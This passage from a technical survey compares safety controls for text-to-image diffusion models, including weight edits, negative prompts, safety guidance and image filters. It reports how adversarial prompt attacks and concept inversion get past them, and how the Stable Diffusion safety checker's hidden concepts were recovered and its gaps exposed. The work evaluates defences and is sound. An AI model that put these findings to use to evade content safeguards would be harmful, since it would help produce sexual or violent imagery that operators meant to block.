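At $\beta = 500$, adding SLD to DUO raised defence success from 0.926 to 0.937, which is one more successful defence out of 95 prompts. Adding SAFREE instead lowered it to 0.842, which is eight fewer than DUO alone.

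Shin and colleagues attribute this to how SLD and SAFREE find their direction. Both rely on the model's response to a list of words such as "nudity", and fine-tuning has trained the model to stop responding to those words. Inputs that are not on the list can still produce the concept. They therefore replaced the words with an embedding learned from 77 nude images that the original model had generated. They kept the edited model's weights fixed and adjusted one text vector until the model predicted the noise in those images well, which took about 15 minutes per model. This technique, called concept inversion, was developed to attack erased models, but here it serves as a defense.

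With the learned embedding, defence success at $\beta = 500$ rose to 0.979 for SLD and 0.968 for SAFREE, but the images differed more from the original model's. Similarity, measured as one minus LPIPS, fell from 0.696 for DUO alone to 0.560 with SLD and 0.557 with SAFREE. The combination can still give a better trade-off if the operator starts from a weaker edit (a higher $\beta$). At $\beta = 1{,}000$, SLD with the learned embedding blocked 99% of the prompts at a similarity of 0.630, while DUO alone at $\beta = 250$ blocked 90% at 0.537.

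The explanation fits the results for violence better than those for nudity. On 150 violent I2P prompts, the weakest edit ($\beta = 2{,}000$) blocked 19% alone and 58% with SLD and its ordinary word list. With the strongest edit, adding SLD lowered the rate from 61% to 56%. Guidance helped most where the model still responded to the words. Shin and colleagues describe the gains on violence as marginal, which understates the gain for weak edits. On nudity, however, SLD blocked only four more prompts even with the weakest edit, although that model should still have responded to the words largely as before. SLD at its Medium setting may be ineffective against Ring-A-Bell prompts. Running SLD or SAFREE on the unmodified model would separate the two causes, but the experiment did not include such a run.

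The formulas predict different failures for other weight edits. In a perfectly trained ESD model, the prediction for the erased name is the empty prediction minus $\eta\,\Delta$, so using that name as a negative prompt would subtract a negative term and push the image towards the concept. If UCE has mapped "nudity" to the empty prompt, the word no longer supplies a direction, and safety guidance based on it would do almost nothing. After Concept Ablation, the negative prompt "Grumpy Cat" would act like "cat" and push the image away from cats in general. These remain predictions, because real edits reach their targets only approximately and Shin and colleagues tested only DUO, but they are a reason to test a combination before relying on it.

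The learned embedding needs a set of harmful images and, in principle, a new search for each edited model, but reusing the embedding from $\beta = 500$ on the weakest edit still gave 91% with SLD and 97% with SAFREE. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) proposes IRECE, a module that doesn't rely on the edited model's response. It uses the original model's cross-attention maps to locate the region of the latent associated with the concept, then disrupts that region at a chosen sampling step. The operator must keep the unedited model available during sampling, which is possible on a hosted service but would defeat the purpose of releasing edited weights.

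## Prompt and image filters

Filters control whether the user receives an image, whereas guidance and weight edits change what the model draws. A prompt filter checks the text before generation, and an image filter checks the finished picture. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* warns that the training data include adult material and that the model is "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". The developers' own mechanism was an image filter called the safety checker.

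### How a prompt filter decides

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a safety benchmark, includes a separate list for each category, with 440 entries for logos, 202 for political figures, 198 for cartoon characters and about 20 for most kinds of sexual, violent or criminal content. Lists work better for concepts that have names than for nudity, because a prompt can lead to a nude picture without containing any listed word. A list that includes "blood" would also block a request for a blood orange.

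A second kind of filter replaces the list with a classifier. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into a vector, and a small classifier trained on labelled prompts sorts the vector as risky or harmless. It can catch wording that is missing from the list. A third kind uses a general language model to check the prompt. *AtelierEval* (2026), which tests how well people and language models write image prompts, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in this way to look for violence, sexual content, hate and similar categories.

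Prompt filters are cheap, since a refused request costs no image generation. But they see only the text, and many I2P prompts look harmless.

### How the safety checker decides

The safety checker looks at the picture instead. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its procedure from the public code, because the developers had not documented it. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into a vector $v$ of 768 numbers. The checker stores 17 more vectors, $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, which CLIP's text encoder produced from words for forbidden concepts. It blocks the picture if, for any concept $i$,

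$$\cos(v, c_i) = \frac{v \cdot c_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert} > \tau_i ,$$

where $\tau_i$ is that concept's threshold. The cosine similarity on the left is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The thresholds run from 0.18 to 0.22. They are low because CLIP's vectors for a picture and for a matching text usually lie far from parallel.

The checker also stores three "special care" concepts, all descriptions of children. If the picture is close to one of these, the checker lowers the 17 thresholds by 0.01. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.185 to "nude", whose threshold is 0.19. The checker would normally let it through, but if the picture is also close to a special care concept, the threshold falls to 0.18 and the checker blocks it, so the user receives a black image.

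Other image filters use the same CLIP vectors with a different decision rule. Q16 compares the image's vector with two learned vectors, one for risky and one for harmless images, and labels the image by whichever is closer.

### What the audit found

The developers had published the 17 concepts as vectors, without the words. Rando and colleagues ran a long list of words through the same text encoder and looked for identical vectors. This took about a minute on one graphics processor and recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. They found close matches for the other two, and a list in an unlinked public repository later confirmed the results.

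All 17 concepts referred to sex or nudity, so none covered violence, gore or other disturbing content. In trials, the checker blocked none of the violent pictures generated, including pictures of children. It also did not restrict realistic pictures of real people. An application developer who relied on the name "safety checker" could not have learned this from the documentation.

The checker also blocked harmless pictures. For a prompt about Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 images, none of them explicit. When the auditors replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. They traced the difference to CLIP, which places pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work). The test covered only one prompt, so it shows that CLIP's associations can cause uneven treatment of people but gives no overall error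 rate.

The developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and explained that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit content. Rando and colleagues considered this reason valid but insufficient, since secrecy kept others from finding the gaps and adding stronger filters. Documentation has improved little. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* now exists, but its entries for training data, testing data, metrics and results contain only "More information needed".

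### A refusal instead of a changed picture

An image filter checks the generated image itself, whatever prompt or starting noise produced it. Recognising a concept in an image is a more direct task than suppressing it for every prompt that could produce it, though filters can also fail.

The filter also returns no image when it detects the concept, so the user has to try again even though the operator has already run the full generation. An erased model returns a different picture instead. For example, a user who asks for a nude statue may get a clothed one.

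Every picture that passes a filter is exactly the one the original model generated. A filter therefore cannot distort tigers when the operator wants to remove cats, the way weight edits do, although it can wrongly block pictures of tigers. A filter's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless pictures it blocks, corresponds to FID or related-concept accuracy. Its miss rate, the share of pictures with the concept that it lets through, corresponds to ASR.

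Researchers have evaded filters of both kinds, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove them.

### Miss and false-alarm rates

*Unsafe Diffusion* (2023) tested four filters on about 320 generated images, 40% of a set of 800 that people had labelled. Roughly 30% of the test images were unsafe, in five categories: sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. The table covers three of the filters. The miss rates come directly from the published recall, and the false-alarm rates follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

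| Filter | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 48% | about 15% |
| Q16 | 27% | about 31% |
| Multi-headed classifier | 22% | about 5% |

The multi-headed classifier, developed for the study, adds a small trained network to CLIP, with a separate output for each of the five categories. Some of the safety checker's misses are images it was not designed to catch, such as violent ones.

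A false-alarm rate of 15% would be a serious problem for a public service. If 100 of every 10,000 pictures were unsafe, the checker would block 52 of them along with nearly 1,500 harmless ones. The rate on ordinary requests is probably lower. The test prompts came partly from 4chan, an internet forum known for offensive posts, and partly from a search for unsafe content, so even the harmless pictures may have been borderline.

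Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, scored the safety checker only on sexual images, which is a fairer test. They labelled about 10,000 pictures, some from the web and some AI-generated, and reported the F1 score, which combines the miss rate with the share of blocked images that were truly unsafe (1 is perfect). The checker scored 0.833 on real pictures but 0.727 on generated ones, which are the kind it is meant to check. NudeNet, the detector used for most of the nudity figures in this field, scored 0.596 on generated sexual images.

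GPT-4V had the best F1 score for sexual images overall, at 0.847. It cost about $20 and took 50 minutes for 1,000 images, or 3 seconds per image, which is roughly how long Stable Diffusion takes to generate one.

Filters did much worse on hateful images. Q16 missed 31% of them and wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% and wrongly flagged 43%. Part of the problem is that UnsafeBench's annotators agreed only moderately on what was unsafe (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement), which limits how well any filter can score.

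### Newer filters

Recent filters are often vision-language models that judge a picture against a written safety policy. Qu and colleagues built one, PerspectiveVision, by fine-tuning the open model LLaVA on their labelled pictures. It reached an average F1 of 0.836 on five outside datasets, about the same as GPT-4V's 0.830, and operators can run it themselves.

Newer filters still differ widely in what they flag as unsafe. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four filters on the same 7.94 million training images. The safety checker flagged 2.43% of them. Among three vision-language filters, LlavaGuard flagged 1.21%, ShieldGemma 1.72% and LlamaGuard-3 12.76%. Filters with similar rates can also flag different images. The published overlap implies that the safety checker passed about 70% of the images that LlavaGuard flagged. Much of this difference may arise because the safety checker checks only for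 sexual content. The images have no human labels, so the figures can't show which filter was right.

Among prompt filters, *DiffGuard* (2024) claims better results than all the image filters in the table above on the prompts used to generate the images in *Unsafe Diffusion*. The comparison is loose because the paper took the image filters' scores from the earlier study, and labels for prompts differ from labels for images.

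*CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tested a prompt filter and an image filter together for cultural blind spots, comparing culture-specific prompts with a control set. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, 97.8% of the culture-specific prompts passed both filters, compared with 90.0% of the controls. With FLUX.1-dev, the figures were 96.1% and 89.3%. These rates overstate the filters' misses if some of the pictures were harmless. Adding the second filter helped very little on the culture-specific prompts, since each filter alone passed 98.9% of them with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

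Recent filters rarely block harmless requests. *AtelierEval* used GPT-5.2 as its image filter, which flagged none of the generated images. Flux-Pro, a commercial generator with its own filter, refused 5 of 7,200 prompts. All the tasks were meant to be safe, so this experiment measured only false alarms.

### Filters compared with erased models

Papers on erasure often mention filters without testing them. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists "post-processing screening" as one of four ways to remove unwanted concepts, along with filtering the training data, fine-tuning and guidance. Gandikota and colleagues concluded that ESD "eliminates the need for post-inference filters", but their main nudity comparison left out filters.

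*PromptSafe* (2025), which adds learned vectors to the user's prompt, compares itself with weight edits and with a group called "content moderation". That label can mislead, because two of the group's three entries are settings of SLD, a guidance method that doesn't block prompts or images. *PromptSafe* also measures success with the multi-headed classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion*. A filter that used the same classifier would score perfectly by construction, so a fair test of a filter needs a different evaluator.

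Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, did compare a filter with weight edits. Espresso, their own filter, uses CLIP but replaces the single threshold with a choice between two texts, an unacceptable concept $u$ and an acceptable counterpart $a$:

$$p = \frac{e^{\cos(v,u)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(v,u)/\tau} + e^{\cos(v,a)/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.01 .$$

Espresso blocks the picture when $p$ is above 0.5. Suppose a picture's similarity is 0.20 to "nudity" and 0.24 to "clean", the counterpart that worked best for nudity. A single threshold of 0.19 would block it, but Espresso computes $p = 0.02$ and lets it through. If the similarities are 0.18 and 0.14, the threshold lets the picture through, but Espresso computes $p = 0.98$ and blocks it. Das and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP to push the two sides further apart, using only ten prompts for each side and one picture per prompt.

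They first compared Espresso with the multi-headed classifier, using I2P prompts for the misses and 200 everyday COCO captions for the false alarms.

| Concept | Missed, multi-headed | Missed, Espresso | False alarms, multi-headed | False alarms, Espresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 39% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Violence | 90% | 20% | 1% | 8% |
| Disturbing | 89% | 53% | 1% | 1% |
| Hateful | 100% | 42% | 1% | 6% |

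The multi-headed classifier missed far more here than the 22% it missed in its developers' test. One reason may be that I2P prompts often produce harmless pictures. If Das and colleagues counted every picture from these prompts as unsafe, some of the recorded misses were correct decisions.

They then tested Espresso against seven weight-editing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They scored each method by CLIP accuracy, which measures how readily a separate CLIP model recognises the unwanted concept in the output, where 0 is best. When Espresso blocked an image, they scored the replacement image. The table includes four of the seven methods. SDD, the only one not described earlier, trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt.

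| Method | Nudity (I2P) | Violence (I2P) | Grumpy Cat | Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| ESD | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| UCE | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| SDD | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Espresso (filter) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

SDD was the best of the seven edits on nudity and violence, but the filter did far better. The gap nearly disappears for concepts that prompts name. Concept Ablation matched the filter on Grumpy Cat, and UCE matched it on Taylor Swift. According to Das and colleagues, this is because the edits depend on the concept's name appearing in the prompt. I2P prompts for nudity and violence generally leave the name out, which doesn't affect the filter because it checks the image.

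Espresso also outperformed the seven edited models under attack. With concept inversion, the edited models scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on nudity and Espresso scored 0.00, even though the attack on Espresso took the filter into account. On violence, Espresso's score rose to 0.40, compared with 0.81 or more for the edited models.

The results on harmless prompts are harder to interpret. Das and colleagues report a CLIP score relative to the unmodified CLIP model, where 1 means no loss. Espresso scored 0.94 for nudity, close to UCE's 0.96, but only 0.59 for violence and 0.37 for Nemo, the cartoon fish. They attribute Nemo's score to the ambiguous name, and it rose to 0.97 on their validation prompts when they wrote "Nemo fish" instead. They attribute the violence score to the fine-tuning, which improved detection but reduced usefulness on harmless prompts. The filter blocked only 8% of harmless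 pictures for violence, too few to explain a score of 0.59. The score uses Espresso's own fine-tuned CLIP model, so the loss probably reflects changes in that model more than any change in the pictures users would receive.

The experiment favours Espresso because Das and colleagues designed the filter themselves and because the judge is also a CLIP model, so it may miss the same pictures. The gap on I2P is probably too large for this advantage to explain all of it. They did not test a negative prompt or safety guidance, so the experiment does not show whether a filter also beats the other controls that leave the weights unchanged.

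## Which works better against nudity and violence

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues compared ESD with SLD and the retrained Stable Diffusion 2 models on nudity. Their abstract describes ESD as on par with both, but their conference poster claims that ESD erases more. They did not test a negative prompt, so the comparison cannot show whether editing the weights works better than using one.

Filtered training data, which roughly halved the number of images with exposed body parts in that test, has looked weaker since. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested version 2.1 on 5,637 prompts that tend to produce unsafe images. It reports the erasure proportion, the share of the original model's unsafe images that a control removes. A negative value means unsafe images became more common. Version 2.1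 reduced nude images by only 3.9% and violent ones by 2.6%. On 30 prompts built from a fixed template, violent images increased by half. The two tests used different versions, prompts and detectors, so one does not refute the other, but filtering is no longer a strong competitor.

### Scores on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Jain and colleagues compared a negative prompt with the other methods on the same model and the same lists of prompts. The table gives most of their results as attack success rates in percent. The three Ring-A-Bell columns are for attack texts of 16, 38 and 77 tokens. The last column is FID on 10,000 images generated from COCO captions.

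| Control | I2P | Ring-A-Bell 16 | Ring-A-Bell 38 | Ring-A-Bell 77 | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 93.68 | 87.37 | 85.26 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 69.7 | 16.71 |
| Negative prompt | 0.74 | 34.74 | 28.42 | 17.89 | 44.44 | 24.00 | 7.80 | 18.33 |
| SLD Medium | 3.95 | 91.58 | 88.42 | 92.63 | 65.70 | 68.21 | 33.10 | 21.17 |
| SLD Strong | 2.28 | 61.05 | 64.21 | 56.84 | 61.30 | 49.01 | 18.31 | 24.40 |
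| SLD Max | 1.74 | 42.11 | 32.63 | 23.16 | 52.10 | 35.76 | 9.15 | 28.75 |
| SAFREE | 1.45 | 55.78 | 47.36 | 35.78 | 36.40 | 40.82 | 10.56 | 19.32 |
| TraSCE | 0.45 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 16.60 | 3.97 | 0.70 | 17.41 |
| Concept Ablation | 1.04 | 89.47 | 91.58 | 86.32 | 9.90 | 10.60 | 5.63 | 24.12 |
| ESD | 2.87 | 35.79 | 29.47 | 20.00 | 12.70 | 9.27 | 15.49 | 18.18 |
| UCE | 0.87 | 12.61 | 9.47 | 10.52 | 17.70 | 29.93 | 9.86 | 17.99 |
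| RECE | 0.72 | 5.26 | 4.21 | 5.26 | 13.30 | 21.77 | 5.63 | 17.74 |
| MACE | 1.51 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.10 | 0.50 | 2.72 | 2.82 | 16.80 |
| Receler | 1.25 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 11.10 | 10.42 | 4.93 | 17.13 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.26 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.77 |
| SalUn | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.20 |

Jain and colleagues copied the Ring-A-Bell rows for the unprotected model, the negative prompt, SLD, ESD and Concept Ablation from the paper that introduced the attack, *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2023). They ran everything else themselves and repeated the negative-prompt run as a check. The negative prompt in the copied rows has six terms, while the one they gave TraSCE also includes "male genitalia" and "buttocks", so the wording could explain part of TraSCE's lead over the negative prompt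 in the Ring-A-Bell columns.

### Ordinary requests

The I2P prompts come from real users, so this column measures how well each method works when nobody is trying to defeat it. The negative prompt did very well, with NudeNet flagging about 35 of 4,703 images, compared with about 837 from the unprotected model, 135 after ESD and 71 after MACE. Only SalUn, AdvUnlearn and TraSCE did clearly better in the table, and RECE had one fewer flagged image.

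Negative prompts also matched or beat the erasure methods in two other experiments. Tsai and colleagues generated one image from each of 95 I2P prompts that produce nudity more than half the time. Without protection, 50 images showed nudity, compared with 12 after ESD, 4 with a negative prompt and 2 with SLD Max. Chen and colleagues gave each method the single word "nudity" and judged the images with a model that answers questions about pictures. On I2P, the negative prompt removed 82% of the nude images, the same as AdvUnlearn, while ESD-u removed 72% and UCE 49%.

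For an operator whose users mostly send ordinary requests, these results give little reason to edit the weights. AdvUnlearn has fewer flagged images in the table, about 12 against 35, but the absolute difference is small. Training it took Chen and colleagues about ten hours, far longer than the 66 minutes that Amara and colleagues measured.

### What 95 prompts can show

On Ring-A-Bell, the negative prompt scored slightly better than ESD at every length, by one or two images. The percentages convert to 17 images against 19 at 77 tokens, 27 against 28 at 38 tokens, and 33 against 34 at 16 tokens.

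A score from 95 prompts only estimates how often the defence would fail on similar prompts. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% interval of 11.5% to 26.8% for 17 failures in 95, and 13.2% to 29.1% for 19 failures. The intervals overlap almost completely. At failure rates around 20%, two methods would have to differ by about 11 images before chance became an unlikely explanation. Both methods were tested on the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison could detect a smaller difference, but it would need the individual results. Adding up the failures across the three prompt lengths, 77 against 81, does not help much either, because all three sets start from the same 95 requests.

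The Ring-A-Bell results therefore do not show whether the negative prompt or ESD works better. SLD Max did worse than the negative prompt by four to seven images, which could also be due to chance. However, 95 prompts are enough to show that MACE, with two failures or none, resists these attacks better than all three.

Judging by the published percentages, the rows do not all cover the same number of prompts. The negative prompt's 44.44% on MMA-Diffusion is impossible with 1,000 prompts but equals 444 of 999. Its other scores fit 150 P4D prompts and 141 UnlearnDiffAtk prompts, whereas ESD's fit the full 151 and 142. One missing prompt changes a score by less than a percentage point. The counts vary more on P4D, where the scores for UCE, RECE, MACE and SAFREE fit 147 prompts and Receler's fits 144. Even if a defence had failed on every missing prompt, its score would rise by about four points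 at most, which would not change any conclusion here.

### Where the negative prompt breaks down

MMA-Diffusion is the largest attack set and gives the clearest result. The negative prompt failed on 444 prompts, ESD on 127 and MACE on five. The gap between the negative prompt and ESD is far too large to be due to chance. ESD also did better on P4D, failing on 14 prompts while the negative prompt failed on 36, even though the attackers optimised those prompts against ESD and SLD and not against a negative prompt.

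UnlearnDiffAtk reverses the order, with 11 failures for the negative prompt and 22 for ESD. A gap of 11 in about 142 prompts is close to the smallest difference such a test can establish, but a later study found the same order.

The negative prompt does better than ESD on ordinary requests, but it loses much of that lead under attack. In the experiment by Tsai and colleagues, 4 of the 95 original requests got past the negative prompt, compared with 33 of the 16-token attack versions. For ESD, the number rose from 12 to 34. Guidance collapse would produce this pattern.

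Methods trained or edited to resist attacks do much better. AdvUnlearn let nothing through on any attack set, and its FID was only slightly worse than the negative prompt's. Its CLIP score fell from 0.304 to 0.286, so its pictures match their captions less closely. SalUn also had a perfect record, but its FID of 44.20 means that it badly damaged ordinary pictures. Chen and colleagues found that SalUn suppressed feet, armpits and bellies even more than sexual body parts, which they attribute to the model associating the whole human body with nudity.

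### A second laboratory's scores

In 2026, Choi and colleagues ran most of the same methods on the same attack sets to evaluate CRG, their own guidance method. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a seven-term negative prompt, and counted an image as unsafe when its NudeNet score exceeded 0.6. Each table cell gives the attack success rate from Jain and colleagues, then the rate from Choi and colleagues.

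| Control | Ring-A-Bell 16 | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 / 92.6 | 95.7 / 94.9 | 98.7 / 85.4 | 69.7 / 65.5 |
| Negative prompt | 34.7 / 21.1 | 44.4 / 45.3 | 24.0 / 33.8 | 7.8 / 18.3 |
| ESD | 35.8 / 2.1 | 12.7 / 24.2 | 9.3 / 15.2 | 15.5 / 29.6 |
| UCE | 12.6 / 15.8 | 17.7 / 36.4 | 29.9 / 29.8 | 9.9 / 12.0 |
| MACE | 0.0 / 13.7 | 0.5 / 12.7 | 2.7 / 15.9 | 2.8 / 15.5 |
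| SLD Max | 42.1 / 78.9 | 52.1 / 88.5 | 35.8 / 78.8 | 9.2 / 50.7 |
| TraSCE | 2.1 / 16.8 | 16.6 / 49.0 | 4.0 / 29.1 | 0.7 / 13.4 |
| CRG | – / 1.1 | – / 16.4 | – / 2.6 | – / 5.9 |

The two studies agree on several results for methods that neither group designed. A negative prompt fails on about 45% of MMA-Diffusion prompts. ESD does better than a negative prompt on MMA-Diffusion and P4D but worse on UnlearnDiffAtk. MACE does better than a negative prompt on every attack set, though its advantage is much smaller in the second study. A negative prompt that names only nudity does better than SLD at every setting.

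The two studies disagree about ESD on Ring-A-Bell. It failed on 34 of 95 short prompts in one study and 2 in the other, a difference that chance cannot explain. The strength setting may be the reason, because Tsai and colleagues trained ESD at strengths of 1 and 3, and Gandikota and colleagues had found that higher strengths remove more nudity. Whatever the cause, a weight edit's score depends on how the experimenter trained it, so "ESD equals a negative prompt" holds only for the version of ESD tested.

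TraSCE also did far worse when another group tested it. It failed on 49.0% of MMA-Diffusion prompts, compared with 16.6% in its developers' tests, and failed more often than the plain negative prompt it was designed to repair. The second group's stricter NudeNet threshold cannot explain the increase, because a threshold of 0.6 flags fewer images than one of 0.45. So far only CRG's own developers have reported its excellent scores, and the gap in TraSCE's results is a reason to wait for another group to reproduce them.

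Chen and colleagues built a new set of 150 nudity prompts with the Ring-A-Bell method and generated ten images for each. AdvUnlearn and MACE removed 92% of the nude images, consistent with their strong results elsewhere. ESD-u removed 44%, UCE 49%, and the negative prompt only 6%. The negative prompt reduced nudity by 63% on the 16-token prompts of Tsai and colleagues and by 77% in the runs of Choi and colleagues.

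The judge may explain part of this gap. Chen and colleagues used the words "nudity, sex, seductive, genitalia" both as the negative prompt and in their question to the judging model, so a clothed figure in a seductive pose, which NudeNet would pass, could count as a failure. But the negative prompt scored 83% on I2P with the same judge and the same four words, so the attack prompts must account for most of the fall. A negative prompt's protection against attack prompts is probably unreliable, removing most of the nudity under some attacks and almost none under others.

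### Whether safety guidance beats a negative prompt

Schramowski and colleagues concluded in 2023 that SLD reduces inappropriate content more than a negative prompt does. But when Jain and colleagues and Choi and colleagues tested the methods against nudity, the negative prompt beat even SLD Max on every attack set. Chen and colleagues had mixed results. Across all their unsafe prompts, SLD Strong removed 80% of the unsafe images and SLD Max 92%, compared with 72% for the negative prompt and 58% for SLD Medium.

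Differences in the text given to each control explain most of the conflict. Schramowski and colleagues gave SLD and the negative prompt the same 20 terms, and Chen and colleagues also used one list of keywords for both. In both studies, SLD Strong and Max outperformed the negative prompt, but SLD Medium did not. Tsai and colleagues, whose Ring-A-Bell scores Jain and colleagues reused, gave the negative prompt six words about nudity but ran SLD from its official code, which defaults to the 20-term list. Xiang and colleagues found that list far weaker against nudity than the sexual terms alone.

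One comparison in the TraSCE experiments supports this explanation. Apart from momentum, SLD Max follows almost the same rule as a negative prompt anchored at the empty prediction, so the two should perform alike when they steer away from the same text. But SLD Max let through 42.11% of the short Ring-A-Bell prompts, while the anchored negative prompt, which contained only nudity terms, let through 11.57%. The most obvious remaining difference between them is the text they steer away from.

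The claim by Schramowski and colleagues therefore holds for SLD's Strong and Max settings when both controls get the same text, but fails when an operator writes a negative prompt for one harm and leaves SLD at its default. A short negative prompt will probably protect against nudity better than SLD at its default.

SLD's stronger settings also degrade image quality more than the negative prompt does. In the TraSCE experiments, FID was 28.75 with SLD Max and 18.33 with the negative prompt. Chen and colleagues measured 33.43 with SLD Max and 26.32 with the negative prompt.

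### Violence

Violence is harder to test because people disagree about what counts and most experimenters rely on the over-sensitive Q16 detector. Jain and colleagues treat their violence scores as indicative only. Tsai and colleagues report the most detailed results. They took 250 violent I2P prompts and made three attack versions of each, which vary in how strongly they push towards violence.

The table gives the percentage of prompts that defeated each control. The "any of three" column counts a prompt as a success if at least one of its three versions worked. The last column averages the three versions' separate success rates, which Tsai and colleagues also published.

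| Control | Original prompts | Strongest version | Any of three | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 95.6 |
| Negative prompt | 28.0 | 80.0 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| SLD Medium | 34.0 | 76.4 | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| SLD Strong | 20.8 | 50.0 | 80.4 | 46.0 |
| SLD Max | 16.0 | 19.2 | 40.4 | 17.9 |
| ESD | 42.4 | 54.0 | 86.0 | 55.1 |
| Concept Ablation | 62.0 | 97.6 | 100 | 97.2 |

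The negative prompt again did better than ESD on ordinary requests and worse under attack. SLD Max, SLD's strongest setting, was the best control in every column by a wide margin. This fits the explanation based on text, because the negative prompt for violence was a broad list (hate, harassment, violence, suffering, humiliation, harm, suicide and blood) much like SLD's own.

Jain and colleagues compared TraSCE's 50.0% with figures from the "any of three" column, 94.8% for the negative prompt and 40.4% for SLD Max. But they describe their test as 750 separate prompts, 250 for each version. If they scored TraSCE on each of the 750, the matching figures are the averages in the last column, which are 73.3% for the negative prompt, 17.9% for SLD Max and 46.0% for SLD Strong. TraSCE would still beat the negative prompt, but by 23 points instead of 45, and it would fall slightly behind SLD Strong.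 In their comparison, UCE scored 89.8% and RECE 89.2%.

Choi and colleagues measured an even smaller benefit. They used the negative prompt "Bleeding, Blood, Gun, Weapon, Wounded" on three Ring-A-Bell sets. On the strongest set, at 77 tokens, 74.4% of prompts got past the negative prompt, 68.0% past TraSCE, 40.0% past dynamic negative guidance and 28.0% past CRG. Tsai and colleagues found a similar rate for negative prompts, 80.0%, with quite different words, so the method's weakness against violent attack prompts does not seem to come from a poor choice of terms. Choi and colleagues did not include SLD or weight edits in this comparison.

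In tests by Chen and colleagues, SLD Max removed 99.96% of the violent images that 248 attack prompts had produced, and AdvUnlearn removed 99.7%. MACE removed 92%, the negative prompt 51%, UCE 49% and ESD-u 15%. On ordinary I2P prompts, with "violence, blood" as the target, the negative prompt removed 87%, compared with 78% for AdvUnlearn, 41% for UCE and 15% for ESD-u.

The simpler weight-editing methods thus appear insufficient for removing violence. ESD, Concept Ablation and UCE all did poorly, and a negative prompt beat them on ordinary requests. Chen and colleagues attribute the uneven results of fine-tuned methods across themes to settings that suit one concept but not another. For example, ESD-u removed 72% of nude images from I2P when its target was the word "nudity", but only 6% of all unsafe images when its target was a list of 14 words covering nudity, violence and horror.

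### The price in image quality

Jain and colleagues found little difference in FID between a negative prompt (18.33) and most weight edits, which ranged from 16.80 for MACE to 18.77 for AdvUnlearn. Concept Ablation (24.12) and SalUn (44.20) scored worse. Choi and colleagues computed FID against the unprotected model's own images. By this measure, the negative prompt (51.74) changed ordinary pictures slightly less than ESD (53.39), the best of the weight edits, and less than UCE (63.30) and MACE (67.49).

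Results differ when a method has to cover several harms at once. With the 14-word list of Chen and colleagues, the negative prompt's FID was 26.32 and ESD-u's was 17.77, but ESD-u had removed almost nothing, so its images would not be expected to change much. MACE's FID was 51.24, three times what Jain and colleagues measured for it after erasing nudity alone. A low FID when a method targets one concept is therefore weak evidence that its FID will stay low with a longer list.

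### Adding the safety checker

None of these scores includes Stable Diffusion's safety checker. Tsai and colleagues ran their prompts with and without it, so a filter, a negative prompt and a weight edit can be compared directly. The figures are for the 16-token nudity prompts.

| Control | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.68% | 30.53% |
| Negative prompt | 34.74% | 8.42% |
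| ESD | 35.79% | 9.47% |
| SLD Max | 42.11% | 7.37% |

The checker alone did about as well as the negative prompt or ESD alone, with 29 failures in 95 compared with 33 and 34. Combining it with any one of the other controls reduced the failures to between seven and nine. The three combinations are too close to rank, but each did much better than any single control, which suggests that the checker and the other controls fail on different prompts. The checker helped little against violence, reducing the success rate of attacks on the unprotected model from 96.4% to 82.8%, as expected given that its stored concepts all concern sex.

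### Newer models

There is less evidence on newer models, and few experiments on them include both a negative prompt and a weight edit. Choi and colleagues tested only inference-time controls on Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3. The table gives attack success rates for nudity.

| Model and control | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, none | 74.8% | 49.3% | 44.0% |
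| SDXL, negative prompt | 20.5% | 14.1% | 6.4% |
| SDXL, CRG | 6.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| SD 3, none | 67.5% | 54.2% | 48.6% |
| SD 3, negative prompt | 13.9% | 20.4% | 9.0% |
| SD 3, CRG | 6.0% | 8.5% | 2.4% |

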